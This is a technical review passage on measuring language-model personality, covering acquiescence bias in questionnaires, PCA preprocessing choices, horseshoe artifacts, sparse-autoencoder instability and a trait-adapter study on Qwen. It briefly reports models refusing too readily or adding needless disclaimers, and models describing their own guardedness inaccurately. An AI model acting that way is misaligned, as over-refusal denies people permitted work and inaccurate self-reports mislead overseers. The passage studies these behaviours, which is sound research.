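The largest comparison between models gives little support to the Big Five. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, gave a Big Five questionnaire adapted for language models to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3 per cent of the variance in scores. Four of the five traits correlated at 0.92 or more, so they were in effect a single trait. When they compared base models with their chatbot versions, they found that training moved scores towards socially desirable traits. If this effect is stronger in some models than in others, that alone would make desirable traits correlate.

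Another possible cause is a habit of agreeing, or of choosing high numbers, whatever the question. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separate this bias from the trait. Let θ be a model's trait, b its bias and m the middle of the scale. Its average answer is θ + b to statements like "I worry about things", and 2m − θ + b to reversed statements like "I keep my cool". The covariance between the two averages over many respondents is then

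variance of b − variance of θ,

if trait and bias are independent. A negative correlation means that traits dominate, and a positive one that bias does.

The correlation ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 across the five traits in 20,993 people, but from +0.61 to +0.81 in 56 models. Meyer and colleagues attribute 81 to 90 per cent of the variation between models to bias, compared with 9 to 16 per cent of the variation between people. Five models gave the same number in answer to every statement. Bias was weaker in the ten proprietary models but still present.

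Bias can also create false factors. If a share p of a scale's statements are reversed and reverse-scored, the average score is θ + (1 − 2p)b, where θ is the trait being measured and b is the tendency to agree. The bias cancels out when p is 0.5, but when p is 0.3 the score still contains 0.4b. If models then differ a lot in b and little in θ, scales with unrelated content will correlate, and PC1 will measure the tendency to agree.

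A stable profile does not rule this out, because a bias can also be stable. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) reports that repeated questionnaires contain stable information about which model is answering, though identifying a model is harder across languages than within one. This finding is compatible with Meyer and colleagues' result.

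Questionnaires written for humans may cover the wrong topics for models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about behaviours typical of chatbots, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers. Twenty-five models answered each item 30 times. A factor analysis of the 240 items worded as direct statements gave five factors: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. None correlated significantly with any Big Five trait after correction for multiple tests.

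The factors replicated well between two halves of the data, with congruences of at least 0.957. But the halves contained different runs of the same 25 models, so this shows that the answers are repeatable but doesn't show that another 25 models would give the same factors. Leaving out one developer at a time tests that better. Most factors still replicated, but the congruence for verbosity fell to 0.61 without OpenAI's four models.

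Contreras then compared the self-descriptions with behaviour. The models wrote 2,500 responses to ordinary requests, three other language models judged all of them, and 151 people rated a sample. The human raters and the judges agreed moderately, with an average correlation of 0.51, but the models' self-descriptions correlated only 0.09 with the human ratings. The mismatch was clearest for guardedness. Human raters and judges agreed at 0.63 on which models were cautious, but self-reported guardedness correlated −0.14 with the human ratings. Self-reported verbosity had the highest correlation with the human ratings, at 0.40, though with 25 models even that figure is uncertain.

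These five factors therefore describe how models talk about themselves, so agreement between a persona axis and a model's self-ratings would be poor evidence that the axis is named correctly. The finding doesn't directly undermine role and trait vectors, which come from responses in character rather than questionnaires.

### Axes of conversations

Conversations can also vary, roughly like the occasions in Cattell's box. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, analyses 309,815 conversations in which users gave Claude a subjective task. The sample drew equally on three Claude models and 20 languages, and The Decoder reports that it covers two weeks in May. The researchers grouped 3,307 value terms by hand into 339, had Claude mark each as present or absent in every conversation, and adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.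 They reduced the labels to four axes: deference versus caution, warmth versus rigour, depth versus brevity, and candour versus execution.

Together the four axes capture 15 per cent of the variation, while Geng and colleagues' first two components capture 59 per cent. The figures aren't comparable, because a trait vector averages many responses while each of Anthropic's labels is a single yes or no.

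The results for warmth are more informative. In Geng and colleagues' data, warmth and intellectual competence are separate axes, so a character can easily have both. In Anthropic's, warmth and rigour are opposite ends of one axis. The two results are compatible, because a single reply that uses more words for encouragement has fewer left for corrections, even when the character has both qualities. The invented models in the table above show the same pattern, as two qualities rise together across models but trade off within each one.

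The Claude models differ only slightly along these axes. On the axis from deference to caution, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 lie 0.14 and 0.09 standard deviations towards deference, and Opus 4.7 lies 0.24 towards caution. Those positions imply that the choice of model accounts for about 3 per cent of the variance along the axis, and nearly all the rest comes from differences between conversations with the same model.

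## How preprocessing and the method of decomposition change the axes

Two researchers can start from the same traits, model and responses and still get different axes. Before running PCA, each has to decide which end of a trait counts as positive, whether to subtract the mean, how to measure distance, and which layer and tokens to use. They could also choose a method other than PCA.

### Keying and centring

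To turn a scale such as warm–cold into a vector, researchers must choose which end to subtract from the other, a choice psychologists call keying. Geng and colleagues always subtracted the first-named end from the second, so their warm–cold vector pointed towards cold and their cruel–kind vector towards kind.

Without centring, keying makes no difference. PCA then depends only on the sum of the outer products v vᵀ over all traits, and reversing a vector leaves its term unchanged, because (−v)(−v)ᵀ = v vᵀ. Centring turns the sum into

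Σ (v − m)(v − m)ᵀ = Σ v vᵀ − n m mᵀ,

where m is the mean of the n vectors. Reversing a vector moves m, so it can change the axes.

Suppose each of 100 trait vectors is the sum of a shared "goodness" direction of length 1 and a part of its own of length 2, with all these parts at right angles to one another. If every scale points towards its good end, the mean contains all of the goodness direction, so centring removes it. The remaining 99 components each explain about 1 per cent of the variance. If half the scales are reversed, goodness cancels out of the mean, survives centring and becomes PC1, with 21 per cent of the variance. If a share f of the scales points towards the bad end, centring leaves a fraction 4f(1 − f) of the variance along goodness, which is 36 per cent when f is 0.1.

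When traits are listed as single words, the choice of word implicitly sets the direction of the vector, because "kind" gives kind minus unkind and "cruel" gives the reverse. A researcher will therefore lose most of any good–bad axis by listing mostly virtues, but will keep it by listing virtues and vices equally. Role vectors don't have this problem, since roles such as pirate have no opposite.

Geng and colleagues' scale vectors point in mixed directions, so their mean is 6.8 per cent as long as a typical vector. Centring, or subtracting this mean, removes at most half a per cent of the total squared length (0.068² ≈ 0.005) and hardly affects the axes. The match with human ratings barely changed, from 0.7647 to 0.7645.

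More consistent keying would have made a bigger difference. If someone reversed scales so that they all pointed towards the knowledgeable, precise end of PC1, and positions on PC1 were roughly normal and unrelated to positions on PC2, centring would remove 2/π, or 64 per cent, of PC1's variance. PC1's share of the total would fall from 36.6 to about 17 per cent, while PC2's would rise from 22 to about 29 per cent. Warmth would become the leading component, although the model and its responses would be the same.

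Centring mainly affected the third component in a set of 134 adapters, which are small trained changes to the weights of Qwen3.5-4B, each for one trait word. *Weight-space geometry of the 134-adapter zoo* warns that the adapters share a base model, a template and a format, so a large common direction could dominate every comparison between them. In *Factor analysis of the adapter Gram*, the three largest eigenvalues of the table of cosines between adapters were 16.8, 13.6 and 10.9 before centring, and 16.6, 14.3 and 6.5 after it. The average cosine of 0.072 implies that the common direction alone accounts for about 10.6 on the same scale. This is close to the third eigenvalue before centring, so that component probably mostly reflected what all the adapters share.

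For vectors with two ends, the simplest safeguard is to skip centring or to enter every vector together with its negative, which makes the mean exactly zero. Both give the same axes whichever end of each vector is treated as positive. The second option requires the exact negative, because a separately trained vector for the opposite trait may not cancel the original. *Personality in weight space* reports that opposite traits stopped being opposite directions after a second stage of training.

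### Scaling and the meaning of distance

PCA also depends on the scale of each coordinate. Multiplying the first coordinate of the four centred traits from the background section by 3 moves cheerful from (3, 1) to (9, 1) and gentle from (1, 3) to (3, 3). The angle between PC1 and the first coordinate axis falls from 45 degrees to 12, and PC1's share of the variance rises from 80 per cent to 94. Cheerful and gentle had the same position on PC1 before the change, but cheerful's is now 2.5 times gentle's, so a researcher might well name the axis cheerfulness instead of pleasantness.

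In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found a similar effect in older language models such as GPT-2 and BERT, where one to three "rogue" coordinates often dominated cosines and distances. These coordinates were frequently not the ones that mattered most to the models' behaviour. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation largely corrected the problem, so it would be worth repeating Lu and colleagues' PCA with rescaled coordinates.

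*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) classifies common measurements by which changes of coordinates preserve them. Any invertible change, including stretching, preserves the subspace that a set of centred vectors spans, but only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling preserve cosines, the participation ratio and the leading principal components. PCA needs a measure of distance because it compares variance along different directions. A difference between two averages doesn't need one, since "cheerful minus gloomy" is the same contrast in any coordinates.

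Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, argue that the ordinary measure of distance may be the wrong one. As *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, a model gives the next token y a probability proportional to

exp(λᵀ γ(y)),

where λ is the model's final vector for the text so far and γ(y) is a vector for the token. Multiplying every γ(y) by an invertible matrix A, and λ by the inverse of Aᵀ, changes the lengths and angles but leaves every probability the same. The training objective therefore doesn't determine which lengths and angles are the right ones.

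Park and colleagues propose choosing them so that concepts which can vary independently, such as the language and the gender of a word, are at right angles. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) gives the formula for token vectors: the inner product of a and b is aᵀ Σ⁻¹ b, where Σ is the covariance of γ(y) over the vocabulary. For the final vectors λ, the matching formula uses Σ itself. The squared length of a change δ is then

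δᵀ Σ δ = the variance of δᵀ γ(y) over all tokens y.

By this measure, two final vectors are far apart if they give the tokens very different scores, regardless of how far apart they are in the original coordinates.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that some later findings of orthogonal concepts, which used the proposed approach, are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces and appear even where they shouldn't. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* gives a reason to keep the ordinary inner product. It finds that, although the training objective doesn't single out this inner product, gradient descent, the usual training method, can favour solutions in which independent concepts are almost orthogonal under it.

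Normalisation layers give another reason to use ordinary distance. Gemma, Qwen and Llama use RMSNorm, which divides an activation by the root mean square of its coordinates before a layer processes it. Stretching one coordinate changes the divisor and therefore the output. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) proves that RMSNorm preserves rotations and reflections, but not invertible matrices in general. In a numerical test in *KroQuant* (2026), a random rotation changed RMSNorm's output by at most 0.0000017, which is rounding error.

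The same rotation changed the output of LayerNorm, an older method that also subtracts the average of the coordinates, by up to 0.92. However, *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows that LayerNorm becomes RMSNorm once neighbouring layers absorb that subtraction and the learned scaling. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) finds that if each coordinate keeps its own learned multiplier, or gain, one can only reorder the coordinates and reverse their signs without changing the output.

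This reply largely works for persona research. Park and colleagues' argument concerns the final step, where the model compares its vector with the vocabulary, but persona vectors usually come from the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to. The coordinate changes permitted there do not affect PCA. The reply would fail inside attention, where Yao and colleagues show that some coordinates of the "queries" and "keys" can be stretched without changing anything the model does. PCA on keys could therefore give different axes for two descriptions of the same model.

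Even in a fixed coordinate system, a coordinate with a large variance can have little influence, because each layer multiplies the coordinates by its own gains. A researcher could repeat the PCA with rescaled coordinates, and again with distances based on how much each difference changes the model's output. If PC1 stays about the same, the choice of distance isn't responsible for it.

### Layers, tokens and filters

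Studies of personas have measured activations at different layers and over different tokens. Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, gave three 32-layer models statements written from 14 viewpoints, covering the Big Five, ethical theories and politics. The activations for different personas differed strongly only in the final third of the layers. Lu and colleagues used the middle layer. The results don't contradict each other, because Cintas and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of short statements that the models read, while Lu and colleagues averaged them over whole answers that the models wrote in character.

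Geng and colleagues compared several layers and used layer 20, where the match with human ratings was highest. Choosing the layer this way can exaggerate the match. The bias is probably small, since the same layer matched best under all three prompting methods and Chen and colleagues had already picked it for other traits. But the layer that best matches human ratings may not be the one where the model's own axes are clearest.

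Yao and colleagues point out that the same coordinate can represent different things at two layers, even when the layers have the same number of coordinates. A low cosine between PC1 at layer 20 and PC1 at layer 25 could therefore mean that the layers encode the same ordering of roles differently. Comparing the roles' positions on the two components avoids this problem.

The filter on responses seems to matter less. On 112 traits, Geng and colleagues tightened the judge's thresholds from 30 and 70 to 10 and 90, and the table of correlations between traits agreed with the original at 0.978. When they kept only the ten most extreme responses for each end of a trait, the agreement was still 0.958. But all these responses had already passed the first filter, so the test doesn't show how including milder responses would have affected the correlations.

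Averaging activations over tokens mixes an answer's vocabulary into the persona vector. Suppose archaic words push an activation 10 units along some direction, and make up 10 per cent of a wizard's tokens but 2 per cent of an accountant's. The two averages then differ by 0.8 along that direction, even if the model represents nothing else about either character. This is larger than the effect of a steady difference of 0.5 at every token, which would perhaps reflect how the model represents the speaker.

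Taking the activation at the last token of the prompt avoids the answer's vocabulary but measures something different. Qin and colleagues found that, for social scale, the axis at the end of the prompt can be almost perpendicular to the axis during the response, even though both order the roles in nearly the same way. A researcher could instead average activations only over common words such as "the" and "of", which every character uses. An axis that still appears can't come from the frequency of unusual words alone, though activations at common words also reflect the text before them.

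### Style as a shared direction

PC1 of the role vectors may partly reflect prose style, as discussed in the section on the leading component. Lu and colleagues observed that steering strongly away from the Assistant often produced a mystical, theatrical style, which fits both this interpretation and the original one.

The failures in Geng and colleagues' dialogue experiment show that style affects trait vectors. Little John's blunt lines scored as cold and self-interested, although people rate him as a warm companion. Denny Crane, a lawyer in decline, scored as focused and precise because he talks confidently. Of the characters tested on the best-aligned traits, 7 per cent had a negative match. Geng and colleagues attribute all of these mismatches to this kind of difference between how a character talks and what the character is like.

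Researchers could control for style by having another model rewrite every answer in the same plain style, keeping its opinions and decisions, and then recording the activations again. If PC1 disappeared, it would have depended mostly on style. It could still be a real dimension, because a model may organise characters by how they talk, but "closeness to the Assistant" would be too broad a name for it. The rewriting could also remove part of a trait, since a character's rudeness, for example, is partly a matter of style.

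### Waves and horseshoes

PCA can also turn a single ordered series into several components that look like separate traits. Suppose four roles form a career ladder, and each promotion adds one new feature of the same size, at right angles to the earlier ones.

| Role | Features | Position on PC1 | Position on PC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| trainee | none | −0.85 | 0.35 |
| clerk | A | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| manager | A and B | 0.35 | −0.35 |
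| director | A, B and C | 0.85 | 0.35 |

PC1 explains 68 per cent of the variance and tracks seniority. PC2 explains 20 per cent and puts the trainee and the director at one end and the clerk and the manager at the other. No feature in this model distinguishes the most junior and most senior roles from those in between, though a researcher might look for something that trainees and directors share, perhaps freedom from routine.

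The pattern becomes smoother as the series grows. If t runs from 0 at the first role to 1 at the last, positions on component k follow cos(kπt), and the component accounts for about 6/(π²k²) of the variance. That gives 61 per cent for PC1, 15 for PC2 and 7 for PC3, even with hundreds of equally important features. Plotting PC2 against PC1 gives a parabola, because cos(2πt) = 2cos²(πt) − 1. Each higher component looks like a wave with more peaks.

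These shapes have appeared in several fields. *Horseshoes in Multidimensional Scaling and Local Kernel Methods* (Diaconis, Goel and Holmes, 2008) found them in votes in the US House of Representatives, using a close relative of PCA, and showed that horseshoes arise when items lie along a line and their similarity fades with distance. In genetics, researchers had interpreted gradients and waves on maps of principal components as traces of ancient migrations. *Interpreting Principal Component Analyses of Spatial Population Genetic Variation* (Novembre and Stephens, 2008) showed that such waves also appear when neighbouring populations are simply more alike than distant ones. *Phantom Oscillations in Principal Component Analysis* (Shinn, 2023) found that data that change smoothly over time can produce oscillating components even though nothing in the data oscillates.

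Persona data meet these conditions when the personas form a series, as Qin and colleagues' five levels of social scale do. If a second component separated the middle levels from both extremes, it would need checking. Successive turns of a conversation, saved stages of training and increasing steering strengths are also ordered and tend to change smoothly. A broad list of unrelated roles is less at risk, but one strong gradient running through it could still produce a curve that appears as a second component.

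Lu and colleagues' results give some evidence against a simple horseshoe that ends at the Assistant. On a horseshoe, whatever lies at the end of PC1 also lies at an end of PC2. Their default Assistant was very near the end of PC1, but well inside the range of roles on each of the next nine components. A direct test would be to predict the roles' positions on PC2 from the squares of their positions on PC1. For conversations, a researcher could compare the components with those of a random walk with the same number of steps.

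A curve in a PCA plot can also be part of how a model works. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes circular patterns for weekdays and months that models use in arithmetic, such as working out which day comes four days after Friday. Yao and colleagues add that no single direction can explain this behaviour. The shape of a plot therefore can't show whether the model uses the curve or the method produced it. To find out, a researcher would need to move activations along the curve and see whether the model's answers change accordingly.

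### What each method assumes

| Method | Assumption | Result | What determines the axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | variance measures importance | perpendicular components in order of size | variance |
| Factor analysis | a few common causes, plus a unique part for each trait | factors and an estimate of each trait's unique variance | the chosen rotation |
| Independent component analysis | sources that are independent and not bell-shaped | one direction per source, which may overlap | departure from a bell curve |
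| Clustering | separate groups | a group for each role | no axes |
| Sparse autoencoder | few of many features are active at once | thousands of overlapping features | sparsity and training |
| Contrast vector | the researcher knows which groups to compare | one direction | the two groups |

For the adapters, which cover a long list of traits, switching from PCA to factor analysis barely changed the first two eigenvalues. *Factor analysis of the adapter Gram* reports that replacing total variance with common variance lowered the first from 16.6 to 16.5 and the second from 14.3 to 14.2. But the five factors explained just 32 per cent of the average trait's variance, and the rest was unique variance.

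Rotation had a larger effect. Before rotation, one of the five factors resembled a contrast between good and bad traits, with a congruence of 0.585. After an oblique rotation, the highest congruence of any factor with this contrast was 0.315. A factor that matched one Big Five trait perfectly would score 0.447, because each trait has a good and a bad end. The rotated and unrotated solutions fit equally well, but only the unrotated one gives these adapters a separate axis of goodness.

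Clustering, contrast vectors and independent component analysis all produce results whether or not the data contain the structure a researcher is looking for. The usual clustering methods will divide an even spread of roles into five groups if the researcher requests five. A contrast vector exists for any two groups with different averages. Independent component analysis returns directions that change from sample to sample if the sources are close to normally distributed.

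Most of these methods also assume that traits correspond to linear directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) finds that much earlier work adopts this assumption to justify tools such as autoencoders and steering vectors. Results from those tools are therefore weak evidence for the assumption. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that treating the Assistant persona as one linear direction is probably flawed.

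Another approach is to look for subspaces without choosing axes inside them. Huang and Hahn (2026), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, train a method to divide activation space into subspaces that encode different aspects of the input. For personas, such a method might separate style from opinions without ranking the directions within style. It could test whether warmth and formality belong to the same subspace, though it probably wouldn't identify a warmth axis.

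### Are sparse autoencoder features stable?

Sparse autoencoders seem to offer a way out of the rotation problem. An autoencoder approximates each activation h as b + Σ xₖdₖ, where b is a constant, each dₖ is a feature's direction and xₖ is its strength. A common version of training minimises

‖h − b − Σ xₖdₖ‖² + c Σ |xₖ|,

where c sets how strongly the second term penalises active features. Yao and colleagues note that this penalty rules out freely mixing the features, leaving only changes of order and sign. The first term still depends on the ordinary measure of distance, so rescaling the coordinates can change the features.

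In practice, training can end in different solutions. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. When autoencoders with about 131,000 features were trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, the runs shared only 30 per cent of their features. Autoencoders with the penalty above were more stable than a newer type that keeps a fixed number of features active. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up activation space, but not a complete list of what the model uses.

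Changing the size of an autoencoder also changes its features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues moved features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some of these features replaced similar ones, while others added information that the smaller autoencoder lacked. The larger autoencoders' features could also be broken into smaller parts. When the researchers trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first, a feature for Einstein split into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

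Danilov and colleagues found that role-play shared many more features with the default Assistant than stories did. Another autoencoder could easily give different counts, although a gap that large may survive. Two autoencoders might also divide the same subspace into different features, and comparing the subspaces would then show agreement that matching single features would miss. Autoencoders therefore can't be a fixed standard for judging principal components, and they need the same replication tests.

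### Choices and checks

| Choice | What it can change | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Keying of scales | whether a shared good–bad direction survives centring | reverse scales at random, or include every vector with its negative |
| Centring | whether the first few components include what all vectors share | report the length of the mean and compare the axes with and without centring |
| Scale and distance | the direction and order of components | rescale the coordinates, then use distances based on the model's output |
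| Response filter | the length of trait vectors and which traits remain | repeat with looser and stricter thresholds |
| Layer | which differences are largest | compare the roles' positions on each component across layers |
| Tokens averaged | how much vocabulary enters the axes | average over common words only, or use one fixed answer for every role |
| Style of the answers | the name that PC1 deserves | rewrite all answers in one style and record the activations again |
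| Ordered lists or conversations | extra components shaped like arches and waves | predict PC2 from the square of PC1, and compare with a random walk |
| Method and rotation | the number, angles and names of the axes | compare the subspaces first, then the axes within them |
| Autoencoder run and size | which features appear and how finely they divide | train several and keep the features that recur |

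## Whether the axes survive retraining and whether the model uses them

The checks described so far reanalyse responses from a fixed model. Researchers can also train traits into a model, repeat the training from a new starting point and see whether the same axes appear again. They can then steer the model along an axis and observe its behaviour.

### 134 adapters and five factors

A September 2026 project did both with the 134 adapters for Qwen3.5-4B. Claude compiled the persona-curvature wiki (2026) from the project's files. The wiki's main account of the project, *Post draft (rewrite, 2026-09-08)* (2026), is an unfinished version of a post called "Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space".

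The traits were Goldberg's 100 markers of the Big Five and 34 words from a longer lexicon. For each trait, another language model wrote a description of 120 to 200 words, then answered the same 445 prompts twice, once as a character with the trait and once as a character with the opposite trait. The researchers then trained Qwen to favour the first answer over the second. They computed the cosines between the resulting changes to Qwen's weights and ran a factor analysis with oblique rotation on the table of cosines.

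| Big Five trait | Best-matching factor | Congruence | The factor's second match, if it is split |
|---|---|---|---|
| intellect | Imagination | 0.68 | |
| agreeableness | Warmth | 0.66 | |
| conscientiousness | Competence | 0.57 | |
| extraversion | Arousal | 0.54 | emotional stability, −0.35 |
| emotional stability | Fearful withdrawal | 0.41 | extraversion, 0.34 |

No factor reaches 0.85, the usual threshold for a fair match. The congruences are still well above the chance level, which *Do the recovered factors map onto the Big Five?* (2026), another page of the wiki, gives as 0.1 to 0.2. Each Big Five trait has 20 marker words, and a congruence of 0.68 means that at least 46 per cent (0.68²) of the factor's squared loadings fall on those words.

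Keeping either five or nine factors is defensible. Parallel analysis keeps five if the table counts as 150 independent cases and nine if it counts as 1,528, though the nine-factor solution mostly divides extraversion, agreeableness and intellect into smaller parts.

Five factors also leave out most of a typical adapter. *The factor chart* (2026) reports that they capture 58 per cent of an adapter's length on average. By Pythagoras, an adapter with that share has √(1 − 0.58²), or 81 per cent, of its length at right angles to all five.

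### A rotation of two human axes

Two factors each mixed extraversion with emotional stability. One grouped timid, nervous and bashful, combining low extraversion with low stability. The other contrasted talkative and extraverted with relaxed and unexcitable. These roughly match what Gray called anxiety and impulsivity.

The wiki describes this as a rotation of about 45 degrees. The congruences allow a closer estimate, because extraversion and emotional stability share no marker words, so their target patterns are perpendicular. Fearful withdrawal lies arctan(0.34/0.41), or about 40 degrees, from emotional stability, and arousal lies about 33 degrees from extraversion. Comparing each factor with the best mixture of the two traits raises the congruence from 0.41 to √(0.41² + 0.34²) = 0.53 for fearful withdrawal and from 0.54 to 0.64 for arousal. Rotation explains part of the poor match, but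 both congruences remain well below 0.85.

The rotation of the axes may be specific to this set of adapters. *The 100-trait sweep on Qwen2.5-3B* (2026) describes the project's earlier set, which used the same 100 markers and was also analyzed with an oblique rotation. In the earlier set, each of the Big Five matched a different factor, with congruences of 0.71 for extraversion and 0.70 for emotional stability. The two sets differ in base model, training text and training settings, and any of these could have turned the axes. The 34 extra words in the later set are not the reason, because leaving them out does not change its factors.

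### Shuffled preferences and permuted labels

*Factor analysis of the null arms* (2026) reports results for two further sets of 100 adapters, trained as controls. For one, the shuffled set, the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in half of each trait's pairs, so that training favoured no consistent direction. Parallel analysis found no factors in this set at any assumed sample size up to 5,809. The average trait shared 1 per cent of its variance with the others, compared with 32 per cent in the real set.

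In the permuted set, each trait name received the answers written for a different trait. These adapters gave eight factors about as strong as the real ones, but the factors did not follow the trait labels, and their highest congruence with any Big Five trait was 0.24. When the researchers relabelled each adapter with the trait its answers were written for, the five factors matched the originals at 0.98 or more. A close match was likely because these adapters were nearly reruns of the originals, with the same starting values and training text.

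The controls make it unlikely that the shared prompts, the training method or the factor analysis produced the factors on its own. But they don't rule out the training text as a source. A language model wrote that text from English trait words, so the structure could have passed from the words to the answers and then to the weights.

The earlier project ran the same factor analysis on the training text alone, after embedding the answers and subtracting each rejected answer's embedding from that of the preferred answer. The average congruence with the Big Five was 0.731 for the text, 0.750 for the Qwen2.5-3B adapters and 0.742 for a second model trained on the same text. The table of cosines from the text correlated 0.91 with the one from the adapters. The researchers had predicted that the text would not reproduce the opposition between good and bad poles, but it did once they subtracted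 the rejected answers.

They concluded that the adapters faithfully encode the structure of their training text. This probably applies to the 134 later adapters too, since they learned from the same kind of text. The later adapters' factors are real in that they come from the traits in the training data, but they aren't good evidence of how Qwen organised characters before that training.

### New starting values

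An adapter starts from random numbers, so the researchers retrained 40 of the traits from a different start. The two adapters for the same trait had an average cosine of only 0.018, but each new adapter was still closer to its own original than to any of the other 133. The table of cosines was also almost the same as before, with a correlation between 0.995 and 0.997 according to the project's pages.

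The small cosine follows from how adapters work. Each one can change a weight matrix only within a set of r directions out of d, and the random start largely fixes which ones. (The persona-curvature wiki's *Weight-space geometry* (2026) reports that the shared random part moved by just 1.5 per cent during training.) Suppose that training without this restriction would give the changes Wᵢ and Wⱼ for two traits, and that the start keeps only the part of each inside its r directions. Both inner products and squared lengths shrink by r/d on average, so cosines between adapters with the same start stay about the same. Between adapters with different starts, inner products shrink by (r/d)², while squared lengths still shrink by r/d. Hence

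cosine across starts ≈ (r/d) · cosine within one start.

With r = 64 and d = 2,560, the factor is 0.025. The researchers measured 0.0265.

The result shows that an axis can return almost perfectly as a pattern of loadings over traits, even though PC1 from one start has very little in common with PC1 from another as a direction in the model's weights. A low cosine between two trained adapters is therefore poor evidence that they do different things. The model card *20Feb-n-plus*, from persona-shattering-lasr, calls four adapters for one trait independent solutions because their cosines were about 0.12. But the adapters had r = 4 in a model with d = 4,096, and the formula gives at most 0.001 for unrelated starts at those values. A cosine of 0.12 is more naturally read as a sign of what the adapters share.

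The replication used the same traits, prompts and answers and changed only the random start. The very high correlation therefore shows that training noise has little influence on the factors. It doesn't show whether bashfulness would land in the same place under another writer's idea of a "bashful" character.

### The same traits when prompted

The researchers also gave unmodified Qwen each trait's description as a system prompt, averaged its activations over answers to 64 questions, and subtracted the average without a system prompt to get a vector for each trait. At layer 16, which they had picked in advance, the cosines between these vectors had a correlation of 0.70 with the cosines from the adapters. *Activation-space analyses* (2026) adds that 45 of the 134 traits had the same nearest neighbour in both sets of cosines, compared with about one expected by chance.

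To compare coordinates instead of cosines, the researchers used a Procrustes fit, which rotates and rescales one set of points to lie as close as possible to another. The fit accounted for 74 per cent of the variance in the traits' positions with the five factors, 54 per cent with the first five principal components, and about 4 per cent with shuffled trait names. Each factor also correlated with its counterpart without any rotation, at 0.92 for warmth and 0.81 to 0.83 for the other four.

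The factors scored 74 per cent and the components 54 because the factors span a somewhat different space, not because their axes are rotated. A Procrustes fit allows every rotation, so rotating the components within their own five-dimensional space could not have improved their score. The way the factors were defined may also have contributed to the gap. *The factor chart* defines each factor as a weighted sum of adapters and describes the activation version as the same construction applied to the prompted vectors. If the same weights define the factors on both sides, some of the agreement is built in, including the agreement without rotation. Extracting factors from the activations alone before comparing them would avoid this problem.

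The wording of the answers also contributes. The wiki's *Activation-space analyses: method notes and limits* (2026) reports that the correlation with the adapters fell from 0.70 to 0.385 when the researchers averaged activations over the user's question instead of Qwen's answer. At that point, Qwen has read the trait description but has written nothing in character, and the traits are already arranged in a similar way, though much less clearly.

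Prompting and training seem to affect the same part of the model's computation. They moved activations about equally far, and their shifts had a cosine of 0.60 for the same trait and 0.34 for different traits. On a scale where the prompt's effect along its own trait was 1.00, the adapter's effect was 0.70 and their combined effect was 1.18, less than the 1.70 expected if the effects added up. This is only suggestive evidence of a shared mechanism, because two unrelated mechanisms could also reach a common limit.

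### An empty region that did not transfer

The word-list problem raised the possibility of traits that English has no word for, and the researchers first thought they had found one. In the space of the five factors, one direction lies 54.8 degrees from the nearest trait adapter, a much wider gap than random directions have.

The interpretation failed three tests. The researchers combined the prompted activation vectors with the same weights that define the gap in the adapters. The result was 47.8 degrees from the nearest trait, about as far as combinations with shuffled weights, which were typically 47.7 degrees away. This test used an earlier version of the gap, found with principal components. They also trained adapters for "cavalier", "blasé" and "insouciant", three words suggested for the region. All three adapters were 66 to 87 degrees from that region, farther than existing adapters.

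The third test was steering. *Steering the unnamed direction on the factor chart* (2026) used the direction's position relative to the Big Five to predict how steering along it would change a judge's scores on five scales. The predictions had the right sign on three scales and correlated with the results at 0.74. Steering along a random direction from the same five-factor space matched those same predictions about as well, with three correct signs and a correlation of 0.73. Both directions happened to raise conscientiousness by about 2.6 points on a scale from 1 to 7, which accounts for much of the apparent success.

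### Why successful steering does not single out an axis

Steering along an axis can raise a trait score even if another direction would raise it more. If the score responds linearly to small amounts of steering, it rises along every direction less than 90 degrees from the most effective one. In three dimensions, a quarter of all directions lie within 60 degrees of the most effective one and so have at least half the maximum effect. If a researcher steers along an axis and checks only whether the score rises, a positive result rules out just half of the directions in that space.

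*The sphere sweep* (2026) tested how freely Qwen can be steered within the space of the first three principal components. The researchers steered it along 72 evenly spread directions at about three quarters of an adapter's strength, and for 48 of them no answer broke down into repetition. A judge that did not know the directions then scored the answers on the Big Five. The profiles changed gradually with the angle between directions, differing by 0.97 for directions less than 30 degrees apart and by 2.81 for directions more than 120 degrees apart.

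Repeating the experiment in the space of the first three factors gave nearly the same result. *The sphere sweep on the factor chart* (2026) reports 45 directions without repetition, and differences of 0.95 for near pairs and 2.92 for distant pairs. Most mixtures of factors produced coherent characters, though we might expect less coherent ones if factors were natural units of the model's behaviour and mixtures were not. A coherent persona at the end of an axis is therefore no reason to prefer that axis to its neighbours.

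The choice of random control also matters. A random direction drawn from all possible weight changes overlaps with almost nothing, so nearly any trait direction will beat it. A random mixture of the trait adapters is a fairer control, but it can overlap too much with the axes being tested. In the earlier Qwen2.5-3B project, such a mixture had a cosine of 0.45 with PC1 because so much of the adapters' variance lay along PC1. The researchers had to remove the first three components from the mixture before using it as a control.

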